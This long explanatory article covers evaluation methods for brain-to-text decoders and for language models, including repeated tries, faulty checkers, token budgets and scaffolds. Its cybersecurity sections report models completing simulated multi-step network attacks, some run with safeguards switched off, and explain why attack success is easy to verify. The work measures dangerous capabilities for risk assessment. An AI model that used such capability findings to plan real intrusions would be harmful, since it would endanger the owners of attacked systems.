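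After 30 minutes of training data, the word error rate was 0.44% with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, with a 125,000-word vocabulary and another 1.4 hours of data, it was 9.8%. It later fell to 2.5% and stayed there more than eight months after the operation. No single change explains the improvement over 23.8%. Willett and colleagues had estimated that doubling the number of electrodes multiplies the word error rate by 0.57, which would reduce 23.8% only to about 14%. The participant, training methods and language models also differed.

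The man also used the device for more than 248 hours of conversation, without on-screen prompts to set the correct answer. To measure errors, the researchers had to work out what he had meant to say by asking him or by studying the context and the phoneme probabilities. They managed this for 925 of the 1,189 sentences from the first 31 sessions, and those had a word error rate of 3.7%. In one session he confirmed the wording of all 43 sentences, and the rate was 2.5%. He could check the system's output himself by marking a sentence as right or wrong with an eye tracker, and he could spell out words the decoder had missed.

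### The Brain-to-Text benchmarks

Recordings from these two people became public benchmarks. Brain-to-Text '24 has 12,100 sentences from the woman, and Brain-to-Text '25 has 10,948 from the man. The organisers keep the correct text of the final test sentences hidden, and competitors submit their transcripts for scoring.

In *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 367 hours of recordings from humans and monkeys, then adapted it to each participant. They tested it with a separate 5-gram language model and with a built-in language model that also handles audio. In their ensemble, a further language model merged the outputs of several decoders. *BrainWhisperer* (Boccato, Olak and Ferrante, 2026) and *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted Whisper, a speech recogniser already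 trained on 680,000 hours of audio. The table gives word error rates in percent on the hidden sentences.

| System | '24, external language model | '24, none | '25, external language model | '25, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, single system | 6.35 | 15.67 | 4.06 | 11.06 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ensemble | 5.10 | 10.22 | 1.76 | 7.76 |
| Boccato and colleagues | – | – | 5.2 | 8.7 |
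| Feng and colleagues | 6.19 | 12.61 | 1.62 | 5.17 |

Whisper's decoder and the built-in model of Zhang and colleagues have their own language priors, learned from large collections of speech or writing, so the columns marked "none" don't show how well a system reads the brain without a language prior.

Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, came closer to testing the signal alone. Their network outputs letters directly and uses no pre-trained language model. On the '25 validation sentences, it got 23.8% of characters wrong, and its most common mistake was misplacing the gaps between words. The network could still have learned some English spelling from its 8,072 training sentences.

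Feng and colleagues also compared three signal-reading networks with the same language models, on validation sentences from '25. Without an external language model, the best network had a word error rate of 6.8% and the weakest 10.9%. A suitable 5-gram model cut these to 2.6% and 5.4%. The weakest network's error rate fell by more percentage points, but the best network's fell by a larger proportion, 62% against 51%. A language prior therefore doesn't always bring strong and weak recognisers much closer together, the way it did in wav2vec 2.0. The choice of prior mattered here too, because a 5-gram model that Feng and colleagues describe as mismatched cut the rates only to 6.2% and 9.3%.

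A component's score can even improve while the whole system's result gets worse. When Feng and colleagues let their network fit its training data too closely, its phoneme error rate on the '25 validation sentences improved from 6.9% to 6.2%, but the word error rate rose from 6.8% to 8.0%. They attribute this to overconfident probabilities, like the 0.99 for "p" in the example above, which make mistakes harder for later stages to correct. Boccato and colleagues saw the reverse when they added recordings from other datasets. Their phoneme error rate rose from 8.6% to 9.5%, while the word error rate without the external language model fell from 9.8% to 8.9%.

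### Fluent text from an empty signal

Implanted electrodes record from close to the neurons, and the low phoneme error rates show that the signal carries a lot of information about speech. Sensors outside the head pick up much weaker and blurrier signals. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields around the head. Both avoid surgery, but a decoder that uses them may have to rely much more on its language model.

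In 2022, Zhenhailong Wang and Heng Ji published a system that generated text from the EEG of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. A network converted the EEG for each word into input for BART, a pre-trained language model. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues checked whether the EEG made any difference. They trained one version on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each on both.

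With the original scoring method, the version that used EEG throughout scored 39.3 on BLEU-1, which measures how many single words match the correct text. The version that used random numbers throughout scored 39.7. The two mixed conditions also scored 39.3 and 39.7, so this test detected no contribution from the EEG.

The scores were so high because of *teacher forcing*. When the system predicted the fifth word of a sentence, the test supplied the correct first four. Teacher forcing is normal in training, but a patient's device would not have the correct words. Without this help, the scores fell to 13.7 with EEG and 14.2 with random numbers. The output was still fluent, but it could be unrelated to the original text. For a film review that called its subject neither particularly good nor monstrous, the EEG version produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in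 1946."

Jo and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other language models. One of them, T5, scored about half a point to one point higher with EEG than with noise when generating text unaided. They gave no significance test, so the difference could be chance, and it is far too small to make a usable device. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several later systems still relied on teacher forcing in their evaluations.

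A noise test is also useful when the signal does contain information, because it shows how much the language model adds to the score by itself. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones (2025), in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, decoded MEG from a person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories. Choosing the best word at each position, without a language model, gave a BLEU-1 score of 19 for real MEG and 7 for noise. When a language model rescored the sentences and filled in words outside the decoder's vocabulary, the scores rose to 25 for real MEG and 15 for noise. The score for real MEG had risen by six points, but its lead over noise fell from 12 points to 10.

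### A shortcut through word timing

Noise inputs can miss a different problem, in which the test setup leaks information about the answer. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) found such a leak in an influential method that Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues published in 2025. The method decodes MEG or EEG recordings of people listening or reading. For each word, it takes the three seconds of recording that begin when the word starts. One network then processes all the segments from a sentence together. D'Ascoli and colleagues reported that this joint decoding improved word identification by 50% on average over decoding each word separately.

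People say several words in three seconds, so neighbouring three-second cuts overlap. If the second word starts 0.28 seconds after the first, everything in the first cut from 0.28 seconds onwards appears again at the start of the second. A network can line up the two copies and work out how long the first word lasted without extracting anything about language from the brain activity. The length helps to identify the word, because "the" is much shorter than most words.

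Jayalath and Parker Jones tested this on MEG recordings from one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech. The task was to identify the 50 most frequent words, with each word counting equally, so blind guessing would score 2%. Decoding words separately scored 9.5%, and decoding them jointly scored 22.3%. They then replaced the MEG with artificial pulses unrelated to the speech, and cut this signal at the real word onsets. Joint decoding still scored 22.0%. A network that received only the time between words scored 22.9%.

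When the researchers generated a separate artificial signal for each word, so that the segments no longer overlapped, accuracy fell to 5.8%. A control that used independent random noise for each word would therefore have exposed little of the problem. The control had to contain no brain activity but keep the overlap that leaked the timing.

The result held for 32 other people and on two other datasets. The original study also supports it. Joint decoding brought an improvement on seven of that study's nine datasets. The other two came from reading experiments that showed every word for the same length of time, which made timing useless as a clue.

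The same kind of control can also produce evidence in a system's favor. Brain2Qwerty, which decodes typing from MEG, also processes aligned stretches of recording together. When Jayalath and Parker Jones gave it an artificial signal, its character accuracy dropped from 34.9% to 6.8%, not far above the 3.45% expected by chance. Timing therefore explains little of its performance.

### The component, the prior and the two together

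Jayalath and Parker Jones then went back to decoding words separately and tested whether a language model could turn the results into sentences. They used a vocabulary of 92 words to write 200 sentences that a patient might need, such as requests for help or water. They assembled the brain data for each sentence from separate recordings of its words, so no cuts overlapped. For each word, they could reduce noise by averaging the network's predictions over up to five recordings.

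The decoder scored each candidate sentence *y* = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) with

*S*(*y*) = Σᵢ *A*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ) + *λ* log *P*(*y*|*q*),

where *A*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ) measures how well word *w*ᵢ fits the brain data at position *i*. The second term is the language prior with its weight *λ*, and *q* is a short prompt saying that a patient is making a request to hospital staff. The table shows word error rates in percent on the 100 simpler sentences, with five recordings per word wherever the decoder used brain data.

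| What the decoder used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Brain data only, words decoded separately | 74.3 |
| Language model only | 73.8 |
| Brain data and language model | 36.6 |
| Noise and language model | 97.1 |
| Brain data assigned to the wrong words, and language model | 88.3 |
| Joint decoding only | 98.9 |
| Joint decoding and language model | 79.4 |

The language model alone is the *prior-only control*. It received the prompt, the vocabulary and the number of words, but no brain data, so it always produced the same sentence for a given length. It got about a quarter of the words right because requests to hospital staff resemble one another. The brain decoder alone did about equally well, and the two combined made half as many errors as either did alone.

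Two poor sources can combine this well if they make different mistakes. As an invented example, suppose the brain data narrows 92 words down to ten, and the context separately narrows the same 92 down to ten, with the right word on both lists. If the wrong words on each list are unrelated, the lists will share fewer than one of them on average. In the experiment, brain data helped most with verbs, while the language model did well on function words such as "the" and "to".

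Joint decoding had no such benefit. Adding the language model lowered its error rate from 98.9% to 79.4%, but the language model alone had an error rate of 73.8%. On the other 100 sentences, the combination did only slightly better than the language model alone, with an error rate of 85.5% compared with 91.8%. The assembled sentences had no overlapping cuts, so a network that had learned to rely on timing had little to use, which might have made the test unfair. Jayalath and Parker Jones therefore retrained the joint network without overlaps, and it still did no better than decoding words separately. They also suspect that information about word length adds less to a language model than information about the word itself.

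These results show why researchers should run the component alone, the prior alone and the two together. An evaluator who ran only the brain decoder would conclude that it was nearly useless, although it can help to halve the errors. Someone who saw only the combined result might credit the brain data with all the correct words, although the language model can guess many of them. The improvement over the prior-only control, 37 points here, is a fair measure of what the brain data adds.

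If the comparison had been with noise instead, the brain data would have seemed to add 60 points. The system made far more errors with noise than with no signal, because the decoder gave the noise as much weight as real brain data, and the noise pulled the language model away from plausible sentences. Noise inputs show whether the output depends on the signal, but they can exaggerate how much the signal adds. Pairing real brain data with the wrong words is a stricter check of the same kind, because it keeps the structure of real recordings and breaks only their link to the correct answer.

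Even with the same brain recordings and network, the combined score also depends on the search and the prompt. With a beam width of 1, the error rate was 67.7%, so an evaluator who skipped the wider search would have thought that the language model hardly helped. Replacing the hospital prompt with a generic one gave 55.2%. Doubling the weight on the language model from its best setting gave 47.7%.

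The decoder with the 36.6% error rate is still far from a working device. The participant was listening to speech, not trying to produce it. The decoder also received the start time of each word and the number of words in each sentence, and it needed five recordings of every word. With one recording per word, the error rate was 65.6%, only eight percentage points better than the language model alone.

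For such reasons, the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does not pool scores from different studies. It compares each result within its own task and test conditions, including what information the decoder received. When a study lacks a control, the survey treats the answer as unknown, not as evidence for or against the capability.

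## Repeated attempts, checkers and token budgets

A beam-search decoder compares many candidate sentences before choosing one. A language model can search more loosely, by attempting a whole task, checking the result and trying again. Even if it seldom succeeds on the first try, it may eventually succeed given enough tries and a way to recognise the right answer. An evaluator who allows one try, or cuts the work off early, may therefore record a much lower score than a patient user would get from the same model.

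### Many tries with a perfect checker

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, so one result doesn't change the odds of the next. The model fails each try with probability 1 − *p*, and it fails *k* tries in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 0.05 and *k* is 50, the model fails every time with probability 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077, so it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A *checker* is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, such as a unit test, which runs code and compares the output with the correct one. A user with a perfect checker can stop at the first accepted answer, so they also have a 92% chance of ending up with a right answer.

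An evaluator who gives the model only five tries will see no successes 77% of the time (0.95⁵), even though a user who keeps trying will nearly always solve the problem.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated tries improve a model's results. One test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in open-source software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one try and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one try. Extra tries could also cost less than a better model. Five tries from DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the problems for about $11 in total, while a single try from GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

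These percentages measure *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one try was right. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any try passed the benchmark's own tests. A user might not have such tests and would then need another way to pick out the right answer. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 tries to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also selected one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Similarly, Novosad's speech recogniser often had better transcripts among its candidates but ranked them too low.

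### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. On each try, the checker accepts a right answer with probability 0.05 and a wrong one with probability 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. The share of accepted answers that are right is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095) = 0.345.

Bayes' rule applies again here, with the model's success rate as the prior. The odds start at 19 to 1 against a right answer. The checker is ten times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so acceptance improves the odds to 19 to 10 against, or a 34.5% chance that the answer is right. More tries can't improve that chance, because it is the same for every accepted answer.

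Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let *t* be the probability that the checker accepts a right answer and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. On each try, the checker accepts a right answer with probability *a* = *tp*, and accepts something with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). The probability of ending with a right answer after up to *k* tries is

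(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ).

The first factor is the chance that what the checker accepts is right, and the second is the chance that it accepts anything. The table gives the formula's results for the example, in percent.

| Tries | Perfect checker: right answer | Faulty checker: right answer | Faulty checker: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 40.1 | 27.3 | 51.8 |
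| 50 | 92.3 | 34.5 | 65.5 |

The faulty checker lowers the success rate by about four percentage points with five tries and by 58 with 50 tries, so a checker that seems good enough in a small test may be the main obstacle in a large one. The rate of false acceptances matters most. If the checker accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the ceiling on the success rate would rise from 34.5% to 84%. A checker that wrongly rejects some right answers only slows the search, provided it never accepts a wrong one.

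Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied such errors in the unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They ran a much larger set of tests on solutions that had passed the original ones. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. For some models, accepted solutions were right less often than a single try from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, so these models couldn't match it however many tries they had.

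Iyengar measured a different rate on the same problems, the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept, and found the opposite order. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, so an evaluator can't assume that a checker's error rate on one model applies to another. The two findings can both be true because a weak model produces so many wrong solutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 2% of its errors. Then 85% of its accepted solutions are right. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 30% of its errors, 97% of its accepted solutions are right.

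Stroebl and colleagues also gave each right solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution that the tests accepted. The best number of tries was then often below ten, even if computing were free, and sometimes zero. Models tend to solve easy problems early, so the problems left after many tries are hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. The size of the penalty depends on the user, because a wrong solution may do much more harm to a programmer who sells the faulty software than to one who can run more tests on it.

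### Tries that fail together

The formula for repeated tries applies to one problem at a time. Evaluators often have only an average success rate over many problems, and putting that average into the formula gives too high an answer. Suppose a model averages 5% because it has a 50% chance per try on a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. After 50 tries it will have solved 10% of the problems, far below the 92% that the formula gives for *p* = 0.05.

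Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how this affects real benchmarks. On 128 MATH problems, the chance of failing every try fell exponentially for each problem, as the formula predicts, but the average over all the problems fell much more slowly. If *g*(*p*) describes how single-try success rates are distributed over the problems, the average success rate after *k* tries is

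1 − ∫ (1 − *p*)ᵏ *g*(*p*) d*p*.

For large *k*, the share of unsolved problems depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero. If *g*(*p*) is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹ near zero, that share shrinks in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ. Halving it then takes twice as many tries if *b* = 1 and about ten times as many if *b* = 0.3.

Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on an average of 27% of tries across the same set of problems. If all the problems were equally hard, that rate would give 96% coverage after ten tries. The measured rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Combining Llama with Gemma-7B gained only 1.6 points, because the two models mostly failed on the same problems. The gain would have been five points if their failures had been independent.

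"Almost never" can still mean sometimes, since the same Llama model reached 98.4% coverage after 10,000 tries. Some of those successes may be guesses, because the scoring checked only the final answer. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solves 0.27% of the problems with one try, reached 57% after 10,000. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's correct solutions to easier, school-level problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, but they did not report such a check for MATH. An evaluator could adapt the prior-only control from brain-to-text research by having the model propose plausible final answers without seeing the problem and counting how many happen to be right.

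Checkers can also repeat their mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six models. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one therefore didn't help. It raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine judgements improved the final result by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

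### Tasks with several stages

Suppose a task has five stages, such as the steps of moving an old program into a new programming language, and a model succeeds at each stage 60% of the time. Multiplying the scores gives 0.6⁵ = 0.078, so the model seems to have only an 8% chance of finishing. But this assumes that the model gets one try at each stage and that a single failure ends the task. A user who can check each stage and allow up to three tries completes a stage with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. The chance of completing all five is then 0.936⁵, or 72%. (These figures are invented, as are the variations below.)

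The chance of success depends on when the user checks the work. If the user can check only the finished program and allows up to three full attempts, each from the beginning, the chance of success is 22%. Both cases allow at most 15 stage attempts, but checking after each stage saves the work that was already right.

The 72% chance requires perfect checks and independent tries. If each check accepts 10% of wrong results, the chance of finishing correctly falls to 57%. If the model always fails at a stage where it has failed once, the extra tries don't help and the chance is 8% again. Extra tries also don't help if a failed one can't be undone, for example because it overwrote the only copy of the old program.

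The 60% may be too high. An evaluator who tests the third stage alone usually gives the model a correct second-stage result, but in real work the model has to start from its own result, which may be wrong. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, designed its cybersecurity benchmark *CyScenarioBench* around this problem. It reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they must put tasks in order, follow a branching plan or repair their own errors. Multiplying stage scores can therefore give an estimate that is too low or too high, and evaluators need to run the whole task to find out which.

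### The AI Security Institute's experiment

A model working on a long task goes through a lot of text as it reads files, writes commands, reads the results and reasons about what to do next. Its *token budget* is the total amount of text it may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). When the budget runs out, the attempt ends and usually counts as a failure.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a large study of such limits in June 2026. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew on results from 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, they ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

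- TerminalBench, with 86 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer;
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 problems from real software projects;
- FrontierMath, with 12 problems in advanced mathematics;
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 expert-level questions from many subjects; and
- HealthBench, with 100 difficult medical conversations, which a grading model marks against criteria written by doctors.

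The other two benchmarks covered cybersecurity and used results from earlier tests, with a partly different set of models.

The researchers changed three things. They gave each run between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. They used *context compaction*, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier part, and the run continued with the summary in its place. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers in a run. A separate model ended the run if three or more answers in a row were equivalent.

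Each model did five runs of every task under each of two conditions. With *oracle feedback*, the model was told whether each submission was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In both conditions, the model then received a prompt suggesting that it refine the answer or try a different approach.

The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The third column compares the usual published budget (or the top of its range) with the study's budget, averaged over both conditions. The last two columns compare the first submission with all the submissions in a run. The gains overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

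| Benchmark | Usual and extended budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Resubmission, no feedback | Resubmission, oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
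| HealthBench | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

Larger budgets helped most on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, although the gains varied widely between models and FrontierMath had only 12 problems. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, uses a baseline of one million tokens instead and reports that performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25% at ten million.

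Oracle feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on this benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro. On both, successful runs with feedback used slightly more submissions than those without, which suggests feedback kept models searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

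Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. Their gains came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less from using fewer tokens. Tests with a small fixed budget may therefore understate the ability of newer models more than that of older ones.

### Which submission counts

In both conditions, a run counts as successful if any of its submissions was correct. With oracle feedback, the model is told which one that was. Without feedback, neither the model nor a user would know, so the user would have to identify the correct submission, which the scorer does here. The no-feedback gains in the table therefore measure something close to coverage.

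McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters by scoring only the first or the last submission in the no-feedback runs. The success rate fell on most benchmarks, and it fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. It didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

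Oracle feedback is realistic for a programmer, who can run the code to see whether it works. It is much less realistic for a question from Humanity's Last Exam, because someone who could reliably tell whether each answer was right would often not need to ask. The 25-point gain on that benchmark shows what a model can do with a perfect checker, which few users would have.

Repeated tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. On Humanity's Last Exam, a language model marked the answers, and the researchers had two stronger models mark a sample again. Of 2,186 wrong submissions, the original grader had accepted one, a rate of about 0.05%. By the formula for repeated tries, this would produce a false success over ten tries at most 1 − 0.9995¹⁰ = 0.5% of the time, far too little to explain the gains. The grader had also rejected 22 of 184 correct submissions, so the published scores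 on this benchmark are probably a little low.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them on one long run or divide them among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that used a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted any score above the median as a success. The gains were under three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and about six on TerminalBench.

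Splitting a token budget across several runs works well if a task needs only a short effort and the model's first idea is often wrong, but badly if every run must use many tokens before it makes progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten short runs than with a single long run.

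Extending a run also affects success differently from repeated sampling. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that each task tends to need an amount of text within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. A model with a budget below this range seldom succeeds, and one with a budget above it usually does, so success on a single task rises rather suddenly. The average over many tasks looks smooth. If the required amounts are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget lets the model complete roughly the same number of new tasks, so the average success rate rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget.

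This makes it risky to predict the result of a long run from a few short ones. If a task needs about ten million tokens, 20 runs of one million may all fail, and someone using the formula for independent tries might then conclude that the task is hopeless.

### Token budgets in cybersecurity tests

AISI first reported the effect in cybersecurity, in work with Irregular published in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The two organisations ran their private tests with unusually large limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, a turn being one step in the exchange between the model and its tools. Models released around November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as evaluators typically allowed, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10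 million to 50 million tokens.

A run at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so ordinary users can afford such budgets. Evaluators spend more because they run many tasks several times each. AISI warned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

The token budget also changes estimates of a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. *More compute, more capability* puts the best models' horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability, at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that followed only the small-budget results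 would underestimate both the models' ability and how fast it was rising.

AISI estimates that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on a week's work. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore hardly affects the short tasks but can make many of the long ones impossible to finish.

This relationship is loose, and newer models can do more with fewer tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. All six are rated at eight hours or more. It failed some attempts at the sixth but solved it every time without the limit, so the token budget caused those failures. According to the same page, the longest task is 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon appears to be an extrapolation, and the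 estimates for long tasks rest on only these six.

AISI knows that the smaller limit understates what models can do. It kept the limit because comparisons over time need constant conditions, and because with a larger one the best models would succeed so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. A limit of 2.5 million tokens may be a good choice for tracking progress, but someone deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know what it can do with more tokens.

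In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI also tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on whole simulated networks. The main test used a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

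Using a better model could help even more than raising the token budget. With ten million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. Later models have finished the whole sequence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026 these two models, with their safeguards switched off, had solved a harder network in every completed run. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even with the extra budget the test allowed.

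Users can also use computing power to improve the system around a model. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimated what an adversary could achieve with eight hours on a single high-end AI chip and no outside help. The success rate on a set of puzzles from a school cybersecurity competition rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point. This shows that such an improvement can take little computing power, but it is weak evidence about current risk because the puzzles were easy and the model was much weaker than today's.

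### Where more search stops helping

HealthBench is the clearest case where the usual token budget is large enough. All six models levelled off within that budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Submitting more than once did raise scores, but 90% of this gain came within three submissions, and the score counted the best submission even if the model later replaced it. Almost every run ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, and extra tokens are of little use to a model that has no new ideas and can't tell which of its earlier answers was best.

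AISI concludes that more compute helps most where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes, for instance by running code. It expects less benefit where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. Both claims are consistent with the arithmetic for faulty checkers, but five varied benchmarks can't prove them. The difference between HealthBench and the others might also come from the grading model, the subject or the scaffold.

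In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the threat therefore depends partly on whether a checker is available. In cybersecurity, an attempt to break into a system often produces a clear sign of success. Someone who wants help with a biological experiment may have to wait weeks for a result and may not be able to tell why it failed. The same low single-try score is therefore less reassuring for the cyberattack than for the biological experiment.

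Readers of published scores often can't make this correction. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study, and 42 of those sources did not state a token budget. AISI now reports results at several budgets and is trying to define a minimum budget by checking whether a model stops solving new tasks as the budget grows. A curve that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit than a single score, but it applies only to the setup that produced it. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout the main experiment and warn that a different scaffold might raise scores that seemed to have levelled off.

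## How much tools and scaffolds change a model's score

Researchers have measured how much the scaffold, which many of them call a harness, affects a score by changing only the scaffold between runs of the same model on the same tasks. Some found hardly any difference, but in one case the model solved 51% of the tasks with one scaffold and 95% with another.

### What each part of a scaffold repairs

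A language model by itself only produces text, so it can write a command but can't run it to check whether it works. The simplest scaffold adds a loop in which the model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. Researchers call the standard version of this loop ReAct. If the scaffold includes a command line, the model can also run its own code and use the results to check its work.

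Longer tasks cause other problems. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies for these separately. They built one scaffold, switched its parts on and off, and ran four models on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified and on 89 command-line tasks.

One part of a scaffold is context compaction, which shortens a run's record to fit the model's context limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and no compaction, 79% of runs on the software problems ended because they hit the limit. Cutting or summarising older material raised the average success rate by 36 points. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, only 9% of runs without compaction hit the limit, and compaction raised the success rate by less than three points. The benefit of compaction therefore depends on how often runs would otherwise hit the limit.

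Another part is a written plan that the model updates as it works. On the software problems, the plan raised the smallest model's success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without a plan, 69% of that model's runs ended before it had changed any file, compared with 28% with a plan. For the two strongest models, the plan lowered the success rate slightly, by 2.0 and 0.4 points. It also cut their costs by about 30%, largely because the models spent fewer steps rechecking their work.

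Fan and colleagues also took away the ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files and left only a command line. The smallest model's success rate fell from 25.2% to 10.2%, while the largest model's rose from 65.8% to 69.4% at less than half the cost, apparently because it could combine several operations in one command. The smallest model kept trying to call tools that weren't there. On the command-line tasks, 66% of its runs without the ready-made tools ended with such a call, so its low score partly reflects an unfamiliar interface.

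A scaffold can also review actions before it carries them out. In Triframe, a scaffold that METR uses, an adviser suggests a strategy before every step and several copies of the model propose actions. Other copies then compare and rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the top-rated one. Like reranking in speech recognition, this works only if a good option is among the proposals and gets the top rating.

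### The GAIA comparison

GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models three attempts at each of 139 questions with each of three scaffolds. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

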